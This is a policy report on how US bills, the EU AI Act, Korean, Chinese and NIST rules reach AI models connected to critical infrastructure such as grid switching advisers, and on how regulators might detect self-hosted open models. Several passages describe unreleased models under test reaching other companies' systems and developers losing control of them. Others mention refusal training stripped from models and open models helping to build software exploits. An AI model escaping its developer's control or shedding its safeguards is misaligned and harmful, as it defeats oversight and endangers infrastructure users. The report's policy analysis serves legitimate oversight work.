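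- provided help with a weapon that is not publicly available;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or assault, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers a model used by an intruder much better than one used by a careless operator. A long blackout could easily cause enough harm to qualify. But if a model cut power to a hospital because it misread a breaker's label, the Secretary would probably have no grounds for an order, because the model would not have attacked anyone or escaped anyone's control.

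The computing threshold would also leave out small but capable models like OpenAI's o1-mini, even when a developer in the top tier made them. The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it, even if developers keep finding ways to train strong models with less computation.

### SAFE and MONITOR

Under the SAFE AI Act, federal evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Act's sponsors announced an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and released a discussion draft on December 2 in a statement carried by Targeted News Service.

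The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Officials could limit how fast a company's models gain capability, or how much computing and other input goes into them, and require set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that the government could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research.

They call SAFE the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable, under which the Secretary could halt a model almost immediately after the bill passed but most other measures would wait 18 months. FRONTIER's outside testing could also take about 18 months to arrive if the department used all its time. Under the July text, the department has 180 days to write its licensing rules, and the largest companies then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a tester. The July text attaches no delay to its emergency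 orders.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the clearest licensing bill of the three, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as under FRONTIER. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as formalising what the Trump administration already does. The main benefit for companies would be having the requirements written into law.

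Private and government testers both face pressure, because private testers need customers and government testers have political superiors. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had drawn staff of the Commerce Department's AI safety centre into reporting informally to one of its offices. That account, in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), raised concerns about the centre's independence. SAFE would give government evaluators far more influence over a company's product, so interference with them would matter more.

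Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under current law.

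### When a model gets out before its release

A release check comes too late if a model can reach the outside world while its developer is still testing it. In the summer of 2026, models under test reached other companies' systems, including in a July incident involving OpenAI. Members of the House responded with a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

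A model that escaped into a utility's network in this way would be an unvetted model in critical infrastructure that no one had released, sold or chosen to connect. The June order would not prevent this, because the government's 30 days of access come before a planned release. MONITOR's approval requirement also applies at release.

FRONTIER does cover models that stay inside a company, though most of these provisions help after something has gone wrong. The July text would require developers to report loss of control as an incident within 72 hours. Large developers would also send the regulator a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and an emergency order could halt development.

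Under SAFE, tests would come earlier, before internal use. Even those might not help if the model escaped during a test, so the draft's power to require human oversight during development may be more useful here than its power to block a release.

### Five models under five schemes

The FRONTIER column follows the July text. "Reaches" means that a scheme puts some duty or promise on the model's developer, or lets the government act against it, whether or not anyone has tested the model.

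| Case | Order 14409 and framework | SI Force accord | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading lab's new closed model | Reaches it if the lab takes part and the model crosses the cyber threshold | Reaches the six signatories | Reaches it above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, mainly through reports and audits | Reaches it, with government tests and standards | Reaches it, with approval before release |
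| An American open-weight model | Reportedly excluded | Only if a signatory made it | Reaches the developer above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Reaches the developer if the model counts as frontier AI | Reaches the developer if the model counts as advanced AI |
| A foreign open-weight model | Only if the developer volunteers | No | Possibly on paper, but hard to enforce | Doubtful, since evaluators would need to work inside a foreign company | Could forbid a release, but could not stop downloads from abroad |
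| An altered copy run by a utility | No | No | An order can cover the copy, but probably does not bind the utility | Only through earlier tests of the original | Only through earlier approval of the original |
| A model never released | No, because access precedes a release | Possibly, through the auditor | Reaches it above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Reaches it before internal use | Not through release approval |

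FRONTIER treats publishing weights as a form of deployment. A developer that sold access to a model and later published its weights would have to file a new report, because the July text lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification. The developer could publish without permission unless the Secretary issued an emergency order.

The July text applies to developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese company with American customers. The Secretary could serve an order on the company, and the order might also bind an American website that knowingly kept distributing the weights together with the company. The order would not remove copies that utilities had already downloaded.

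An altered copy is harder to classify. Suppose a utility downloads a large American open-weight model, retrains it on its own substation manuals and compresses it to run on a cheaper computer. Months later, the Secretary issues an order against the original. Under the FRONTIER Act, the order would normally cover the utility's copy too, along with any other version that someone had retrained, compressed or merged with another model.

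But the bill treats holders of those versions differently. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew about the order and acted together with them. A utility working alone, with a copy it downloaded before the order, does not seem to fit any of these descriptions. The utility's use also falls outside the Secretary's basic power, which is to restrict a frontier developer's own development, release or internal use of a model.

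The utility might conceivably count as a frontier developer. The definition of a frontier model adds the computation used in later retraining to that of the original run, so a utility that modestly retrained a huge model could be said to have exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The more natural reading is that the utility trained only its own small addition. Even if a court chose the broader reading, the utility's main duties would be to report serious incidents and, if it supplied the model to others, to publish a report. The bill would still not require anyone to check the connection to the substation.

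### Does any scheme put a duty on the operator?

None of the five requires infrastructure operators to get approval before connecting a model. The June order comes closest to addressing operators, but only with advice. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that infrastructure companies watch for guidance from CISA. All six signatories of the SI Force accord are technology companies. SAFE places liability on developers, and MONITOR requires whoever releases the model to get approval.

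The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. But states could still have regulated organisations that deploy or use AI, including a power company that wanted to connect a downloaded model to its breakers.

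## Do laws that classify AI by its use reach infrastructure operators?

The European Union already puts legal duties on organisations that use AI. Its 2024 AI Act classes some infrastructure uses as high-risk, but the rules for those uses will not apply until December 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar list of "high-impact" uses. China requires companies to file generative AI services with its internet regulator before offering them to the public. The United States is preparing voluntary guidance.

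Suppose a utility downloads an open-weight language model, retrains it on company manuals and switching records, and feeds it live data from the grid. When a line fails or needs maintenance, the system recommends which circuit breakers to open and close, and an engineer approves each step. A bad recommendation could black out a district or send current through a line that someone is repairing.

| | Who is responsible under the AI rules? | What must happen before use? | How would an authority learn of a breach? |
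|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, from December 2027 | The utility, if the system is high-risk | The utility assesses its own system and registers it | From an inspection, a complaint or the utility's own reports |
| South Korea | Probably nobody, because the utility supplies the system to no one | Probably nothing | From a complaint or a ministry investigation, if the Act applies at all |
| China | Nobody under the filing rules, which exclude internal use | Nothing under the filing rules | Not through the filing system |
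| United States | Nobody; the utility answers for the grid under other rules | Whatever checks the utility chooses, beyond existing security rules | From ordinary outage or cyber incident reports, which may not mention AI |

### When is a switching adviser high-risk in Europe?

The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in SpringLex (2024), includes AI systems intended as "safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Payment systems are not in that category. Neither is a water company's letter-writing software, so the company's duties depend mostly on what counts as a safety component.

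The EU rewrote that definition in July 2026 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The amendments exclude systems that serve only convenience, efficiency, automation or similar ends unrelated to safety, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the failure test can catch systems that seem at first unrelated to safety.

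The switching adviser looks high-risk on the failure test alone, because a wrong recommendation could electrocute a line worker. The European Commission's draft guidelines in *Critical Infrastructure* make this less certain. Their examples classify a system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns, but not a system that warns the control room of a likely outage, even though staff may switch loads in response. The Commission reasons that the warning only gives staff more options and that a false warning does not create an outage.

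A false switching recommendation is different because an engineer who follows it can cause an outage, so the adviser seems closer to the high-risk example. The utility could reply that its system never acts alone, which is part of the Commission's case for leaving out the outage warning. That reply would be weak if tired staff approve whatever the system recommends.

Another of the European Commission's examples, a system that forecasts grid imbalances, is hard to reconcile with the failure test. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and interrupt supply, yet it excludes the system because the link to harm is indirect. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 June 2026, about two weeks before the EU adopted the new definition, and the examples were still drafts in September. The final guidelines may classify some of them differently.

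The draft also narrows the high-risk category by user. According to the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the operator must be a "critical entity", an organisation its government has designated under a separate EU law on resilience. An adviser that is high-risk at a designated utility would therefore be unregulated at a smaller, undesignated one. Operators do not have to tell suppliers about their designation. They can write the high-risk requirements into their purchasing terms, but a utility that forgets to do so could receive a product whose maker never considered the rules.

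A utility that builds its own system also defines its purpose. A manager might describe the adviser as a tool for reducing energy losses. The failure test should still cover it, but nobody outside the company reviews that judgment beforehand.

The Act separately exempts listed uses that pose no significant risk, but a utility claiming this exemption must write down its reasoning and register the system. A utility that decides its AI adviser is not a safety component at all has neither duty, so it leaves less for an inspector to find even though its claim is broader. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a plant does more than a minor supporting task.

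### The utility becomes its own supplier

The Act places most duties on the "provider". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, this is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, according to the definition in SpringLex. The utility would therefore be both the provider of its adviser and the operator, or "deployer" in the Act's terms.

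The European Commission's text of *Article 25* achieves the same result in a different way. Anyone who gives a general-purpose AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Of the four systems, this one addresses downloaded models most clearly, because it shifts responsibility to the organisation that chose the high-risk use.

The developer would normally remain responsible for the model itself. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold of one third of the original training computation, above which a modification creates a new model with a new provider. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the utility would have to use about 10<sup>24</sup> operations to retrain it. Retraining on manuals and switching records would take a tiny fraction of that.

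The utility may get little help from the developer. An original provider must normally give the new provider technical documents, known limitations and access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which an open-weight developer could do in its licence. The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplied the model. The exemption for suppliers of free, open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking these rules but do not explain how a utility that downloaded a model would get this agreement from a developer overseas.

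### Who checks the adviser?

A provider must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and design the system so people can oversee it. It must also show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, for infrastructure, the provider itself decides whether it has met these requirements, with no outside body involved.

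The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the procedure. The utility would:

1. verify that its quality management system, the company's procedures for building and maintaining the adviser, meets the Act's standard;
2. compare the technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems;
3. verify that the way it designed and developed the adviser, and its plan for monitoring it, match the documentation.

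It would then sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark. No outsider has to test the model or visit the control room. The Commission can later require outside assessment for infrastructure, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

Self-assessment can still stop some careless deployments. An engineer who wants to connect a model over a weekend would need a risk assessment and a plan for human oversight, and a colleague might notice the problem while writing them. Self-assessment does much less when the whole company is overconfident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by retraining it, and that standard evaluations often miss the change. A utility that relied on the original developer's test results could sign an incorrect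 declaration in good faith.

Once the adviser is running, the utility also has an operator's duties. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, it must follow the instructions for use, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the utility has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. These duties work best when the provider is a separate company that can judge the problem independently, but here the control room would be reporting to colleagues at the same utility.

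A system that is substantially modified needs a new assessment, even if the same operator keeps using it. This could apply when a supplier replaces the model inside a product through a routine update, depending on what counts as substantial. The Commission was still writing guidelines on that in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE.

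### How would a European authority find out?

Most high-risk systems go into an EU-wide database, but the European Commission's text of *Article 49* requires infrastructure systems to be registered at national level. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* directs companies to their own authorities for details. An inspector can use a national register to see which utilities have declared a system, but needs another source, such as a complaint, a visit or an accident, to find an undeclared one.

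Accident reports may not reach the AI regulator either. The European Commission's text of *Article 73* gives a provider two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for most other serious incidents. But the definition of a serious incident quoted in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance covers infrastructure disruption only if it is "serious and irreversible", so a blackout that engineers repair the same day might not qualify.

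The two-day deadline may also rarely apply. Where a provider already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, the AI Act requires reports only of violations of fundamental rights. According to Latham & Watkins, a law firm, the draft guidance treats critical infrastructure under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, as such a case. A utility would then report a blackout to its cybersecurity authority. That makes sense if the system was hacked, but works less well if an engineer followed a model's bad advice, because the utility may not regard the event as a cyber incident, or may blame the engineer without mentioning the model.

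If the AI regulator does learn of a breach, an energy company could face a penalty of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the legal news site Mondaq. That should worry a utility's lawyers, and through them its engineers, more than any other penalty for misusing AI in the four systems.

### A start date in 2027, with exceptions

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the infrastructure uses on the Act's list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of certain regulated products. A European utility that connects its adviser in December 2026 therefore needs no assessment under the high-risk rules.

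A system may still be exempt in 2028, because any system already in service on the start date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Union amendments also let a supplier that lawfully sold one unit before that date keep selling identical units afterwards. The exemption means utilities don't have to remove working equipment, but it gives companies a reason to install systems early and then avoid improving them. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those at some publicly owned utilities, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

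Using an open model would not exempt the adviser. The Act's exemption for free and open-source AI systems ends when somebody puts one into service for a high-risk use, according to the text published by the software consultancy INNOQ. The Act excludes military systems only when their purpose is "exclusively" military, defence or national security, in the wording quoted by Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. A utility could not use that exclusion merely because a city's grid also supplies an army base.

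### South Korea regulates those who supply AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act lists energy supply, drinking water production, nuclear facilities and the operation of transport systems among the fields where AI can be high-impact. To be high-impact, a system must also be capable of seriously affecting life, physical safety or basic rights. The company supplying the system must review it in advance and make the first decision on whether it meets the definition, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT for confirmation.

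A company with a high-impact system must prepare a risk management plan, protect users, assign people to supervise the system and keep records of what it has done. It must also be able to explain the system's results as far as the technology allows. Independent testing is not compulsory. The Act requires companies only to "endeavour" to obtain verification or certification beforehand, though public bodies must consider verified products first when they want high-impact AI. That preference could have some effect in the electricity sector, since the state owns a majority of the country's main power company.

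These duties apply to companies that develop and supply AI, or that use it to provide products or services to others. The Act distinguishes these businesses from organisations that merely use AI, and the more natural reading treats the utility as a user, because it supplies its adviser to nobody. The ministry could still argue that the utility provides a service with the help of AI, since it sells electricity. A vendor selling the same adviser to the utility would have to meet every duty on the list. The law therefore covers careless suppliers much better than careless operators, and the utility can avoid the main duties by building the adviser itself.

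The penalties are small, with a maximum administrative fine of 30 million won (about $20,000). The ministry can fine a company that fails to tell users they are dealing with high-impact or generative AI, a foreign company that fails to appoint a required local representative, or anyone who ignores an order to stop or correct a violation. A company that never wrote a risk management plan would first receive an order and would pay a fine only if it disobeyed. When the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year, so it should not fine anyone before late January 2027.

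The fine would cost a large power company less than a few days of an engineering consultant's time. An order to switch off a system would matter more, but the ministry can issue one only if it knows about the system, and the Act creates no public register of high-impact AI.

### China's filing system stops at the company gate

China has the most experience of requiring AI companies to seek approval before they launch. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover both open and closed models, according to Özcan and colleagues. They note that the rules focus more on matters such as content control, intellectual property and user rights than on testing models for unexpected behaviour.

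In China, a company must file a security assessment before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews the assessment and passes it to the national office. The company cannot launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing, so in practice filing works much like a licence. A company that builds its product on somebody else's approved model can often use a simpler local registration. By the end of 2024 the national regulator had accepted 302 services, and local offices had registered another 105 applications.

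A 2024 technical standard shows what the reviewers look for. The applicant prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. Most of the risks the standard lists concern content, such as political material, discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights, but it also calls for safeguards suited to the danger in automatic control and critical information infrastructure. A good score on questions about politics would not help a grid engineer judge whether the model can read a switching diagram.

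The utility would not have to take the test anyway, because the interim rules expressly exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The utility would probably need to file or register a website chatbot that answered questions about bills, but it would not need to do either for the adviser in its control room. It still has obligations under China's separate security rules for critical information infrastructure, but those rules do not extend the AI filing requirement to internal models.

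The system's enforcement record gives some idea of how well a national register works against companies that ignore it. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and public services that had skipped filing or registration were among its first targets. That June the agency reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, mini-programs and agents, removed more than 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content, and acted against about 3,700 accounts.

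The number of products in the campaign is more than eleven times the number of services filed by the end of 2024, so breaking the rules was clearly common even under a strict regulator. But the campaign also covered products that cloned voices or faces without consent and tools that digitally undressed people, and the regulator did not count unregistered services separately. It also did not estimate how many unregistered services it missed, so nobody can calculate a detection rate.

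These were also the easiest violations to find. A public app usually reaches its users through an app store or a large platform, which the regulator can search or order to remove the app. An AI adviser on a utility's private network has no public listing and is used by perhaps a dozen employees. A register for internal infrastructure AI would probably catch a smaller share of violators than China's does, unless inspectors could enter control rooms and knew what to look for.

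### The American profile is still a concept

NIST's planned profile is aimed directly at infrastructure operators, so in that respect it fits the switching adviser better than the Korean and Chinese rules do. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the project's April concept note, describes a profile that is meant to help operators state their requirements in terms that developers and suppliers can act on. The profile would build on NIST's existing AI risk management framework and account for old equipment and widely spread sites.

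Several of the planned requirements would be hard for a language model to meet. One is deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. A language model's output is often partly random, so two identical faults could lead to different switching plans. The utility could reduce the randomness, or pass each plan through conventional software that rejects any step that breaks a fixed safety rule. The note also calls for systems that fail safely and "degrade gracefully", losing functions gradually as conditions worsen while alerting human supervisors.

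One of its examples is a diagnostic assistant with an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, data and other components inside a product. CISA urges operators to demand a similar component list. The bill of materials would reveal a swapped model only if the supplier kept it accurate.

Sheh and Stanley suggest that the profile in the concept note might also cover AI agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own, with tested limits on what the agents can do. McCann FitzGerald reports that the EU's draft guidelines exclude systems used solely for cybersecurity from the critical infrastructure category. The exclusion seems reasonable for software that only watches network traffic. But an agent that can disconnect computers during an attack might cut off the control room by mistake, so the American approach of judging it by what it can do to the plant is better.

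Operators do not yet have a profile to follow. In June 2026, NIST's *Concept Note* page listed the April document, a mailing list and a planned discussion channel, but no draft profile. Even a finished profile would not create a provider role, a register or a duty to report, and no official would be responsible for checking a utility's claim that its switching adviser followed it. The grid's mandatory security standards would still apply.

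## Can a regulator tell which open models are running, and where?

Under the European rules, regulators will mostly learn about a utility's AI systems from the utility. A regulator who doubts the utility's declaration needs an independent way to check it, as a tax inspector can check a return against bank records.

Suppose an engineer puts a small server in a substation to explain alarms to the night shift. The server has no internet connection and runs a downloaded model, retrained on the utility's manuals, that nobody has reviewed. A regulator could detect the model from outside only if some trace of it left the building.

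### How small can the computer be?

Anyone can estimate how much memory a model's weights need by multiplying the number of parameters (the individual weights) by the bits each one takes up, then dividing by eight to get bytes. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each. Users can round them to 4 bits, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size but loses some accuracy. At 4 bits, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters need 70 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 billion bytes, or 35 GB.

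| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Hardware that can hold the 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | One 80 GB AI chip |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | One server with eight 80 GB chips |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Three such servers |

The bottom row is the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for download in November 2026, according to the company's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page.

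The calculation leaves out working memory. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for every token, meaning a word or part of a word. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 stores about a third of a megabyte per token, so 100,000 tokens of alarm logs and manuals would add about 33 GB, almost as much as the compressed weights. Each additional user needs separate working memory. The software also takes some memory, and a model that barely fits may answer slowly. A trillion-parameter model leaves 140 GB of an eight-chip server's 640 GB for working memory and software.

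Most people who run their own models choose much smaller ones. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a survey of computers running Ollama, a popular free program for using downloaded models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 26% of the machines. Of the model versions in the survey, compressed or uncompressed, 72% were in 4-bit formats. At 4 bits, a model with 14 billion parameters needs 7 GB. A computer that can run it would fit in an equipment cabinet, and the utility may already own several.

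### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open and closed models in days. Raschka took the best open model's score on a combined index of tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The gap grew by a day each day because no other open model overtook Kimi. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

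The research group Epoch AI estimated an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026. Both figures compare models that the public can use, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

Hacking ability matters more to a power company than average performance across many subjects, and open models trail further in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open model for hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found it four to seven months behind. Its earlier tests had shown a gap of six to ten months.

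Six months is not long for an operator that must wait for a planned outage to update equipment. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per release.

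The substation server would run something weaker than the leading open models, which need several large servers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. If that pattern has continued, such a card can now run something comparable to the leading models of late 2025. Many owners run older models, though, so a model found in a substation might well be an old one. The three most common model families in the SentinelLABS survey, which ran until late 2025, were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, and the last two date from the middle of 2024.

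### What happens to a model after download?

Users soon make altered versions of a popular model. They retrain it on their own documents, compress it, merge it with another model, or remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted around 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026). Many of them are altered versions of other models on the site.

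*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found that other users had repackaged each original uncensored model an average of 2.4 times, so deleting the original would usually leave copies behind. It also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used such models, and classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious.

A regulator might try to track models with a list of hashes, but a hash matches only exact copies, and compression changes nearly every weight. The model in the substation would not match the list even if the regulator had reviewed the original. Names are also unreliable, because Ollama has a command that copies a model under any name the user chooses. The engineer could call it "alarm-helper" without meaning to hide anything.

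An investigator with both models' files could compare their weights. Light retraining leaves most weights close to their original values, so the comparison can reveal a common ancestor. The investigator could also put the same questions to both models and compare the answers. Either way, someone must first find the machine and get access to it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review from August 2026, treats tracing a model's origin as an unsolved problem. That would complicate enforcement of the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency orders would cover altered copies, because someone would have to show that a renamed, compressed file descended from the model named in the order.

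The documentation published with open models helps regulators less than it should. A developer usually describes a model in a "model card", a page that accompanies the download. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. All but two had a card, and 376 had fields about safety, but many safety sections contained only general warnings and didn't explain how the model had been tested. The more popular models were no better documented than the less popular ones, and download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered governance.

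Chae and colleagues also describe a "hidden heritage" problem. Developers often train one model on the output of another, and few disclose this in any standard way. A utility could reject one company's model on security grounds and then install a second model that had acquired the first one's behavior through such training, and the second model's card might not mention the connection.

Gaps in a model's record can hide added code as well as the model's ancestry. Some models come with program code that runs when the user loads them, and Moonshot AI's loading instructions for Kimi K3.1 Pro turn on the setting that allows this. Someone who repackages such a model can add their own code, and an engineer who downloads the copy may run that code without having read it.

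Developers cannot fill these gaps by monitoring their users. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 models had permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow almost any use. Even a developer that restricts use has few practical ways to detect a breach. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. Download records are little help in locating running models, because a company can download a model once and copy it to a hundred sites.

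### What internet scans have found

Researchers have tried to count self-hosted models by scanning the internet. If Ollama accepts outside requests, it normally does so through port 11434, one of the numbered channels that programs use to communicate. Its reply identifies it as Ollama, so a scanner can contact huge numbers of addresses and record which ones give that reply.

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched for 15 programs using FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices. They found 320,102 services in April 2025, about half of them running Ollama. The total overstates the number of language models because it includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, a general tool for writing code, and 15,219 copies of ComfyUI, which people use mainly to make images.

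*Ollama Drama* (2025), by the internet-mapping company Censys, reports a much smaller count from September 2025. Censys then worked with SentinelLABS on a longer survey, which they published in January 2026.

| Study | Period | Machines running Ollama | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 155,423 | Entries in the FOFA search engine |
| Censys | September 2025 | 10,600 | Public machines found by its own scans |
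| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 | Every machine observed at least once |

Time probably explains most of the difference between the lower two rows. More than a third of the 175,108 machines appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Home internet addresses also change, so one computer may have been counted several times.

The April figure is harder to explain, because it describes a single date yet is almost 15 times the Censys count. Hou and colleagues checked a sample of their results by hand, but FOFA may have kept entries for machines that had since gone offline, and some entries could have been decoys. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built a decoy that imitated Ollama without running a model. Over 84 days it received 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most were automated searches, though some visitors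 tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software or take control of the model's tools. A scan that relied on Ollama's usual reply could have counted the decoy as a real server.

Censys also sent each machine it found two questions, including "What is your purpose?" About 1,500 of the 10,600 machines responded to at least one. These responses are the strongest evidence of working models in any of these studies, but the count is also the smallest.

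Finding a machine reveals little about who owns it or what it is used for. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method, and many others were on home connections, where an address identifies an internet provider but not a named person. It also reports that 48% of the machines advertised "tool calling", which means that the model can ask for a tool, such as a web search or a command. SentinelLABS treats this as a sign that the machines were connected to outside software, but the label doesn't show whether anyone has connected a tool, which is what matters for a power company.

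Scans could still catch some careless operators who leave a model exposed to the internet, the same kind of mistake that left Siemens controllers reachable. A government agency could compare the results with the internet addresses that utilities are known to use, and it would cost little to warn the owner of any exposed model.

A scan would not find the server in the substation. SentinelLABS explains that a standard Ollama installation accepts requests only from the computer it runs on until someone changes a setting, although Hou and colleagues describe Ollama as public by default. Even after that change, a firewall would normally block a scanner's request. Scans also miss machines with no network connection and models built into other products. A scan of only the usual port would miss some public servers too, since Censys found that over a quarter of Ollama servers used a different one.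 Nobody knows what share of all running models is public, so regulators can't reliably estimate the total from these counts.

### Asking the staff

Surveys of employees may reveal models that no scanner could reach. In 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries, and 78% of those who used AI at work said they had brought their own tools. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy.

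These surveys suggest that staff do not generally wait for permission. But they mostly concern chatbots in a web browser, which a company can detect on its own network, and staff who bring their own tools to work are not necessarily defying a ban. Neither survey gives a figure for downloaded models or for control rooms, where staff work under stricter rules than in most offices. An engineer who had broken a safety rule also might not admit it, even anonymously.

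### Would a cloud company know its customer?

If the substation model ran on rented computers, at least one outside company would have a record of the customer. Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and some researchers want the same duty for companies that rent out computers for advanced AI. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews these proposals, under which a cloud company would check a customer's identity, keep records, and cut off a customer who broke the rules.

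Parts of this are already ordinary business practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI tie requests to a customer account and keep logs, though Ansari distinguishes that from a full legal identity check. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but the rule would not have covered American customers such as utilities.

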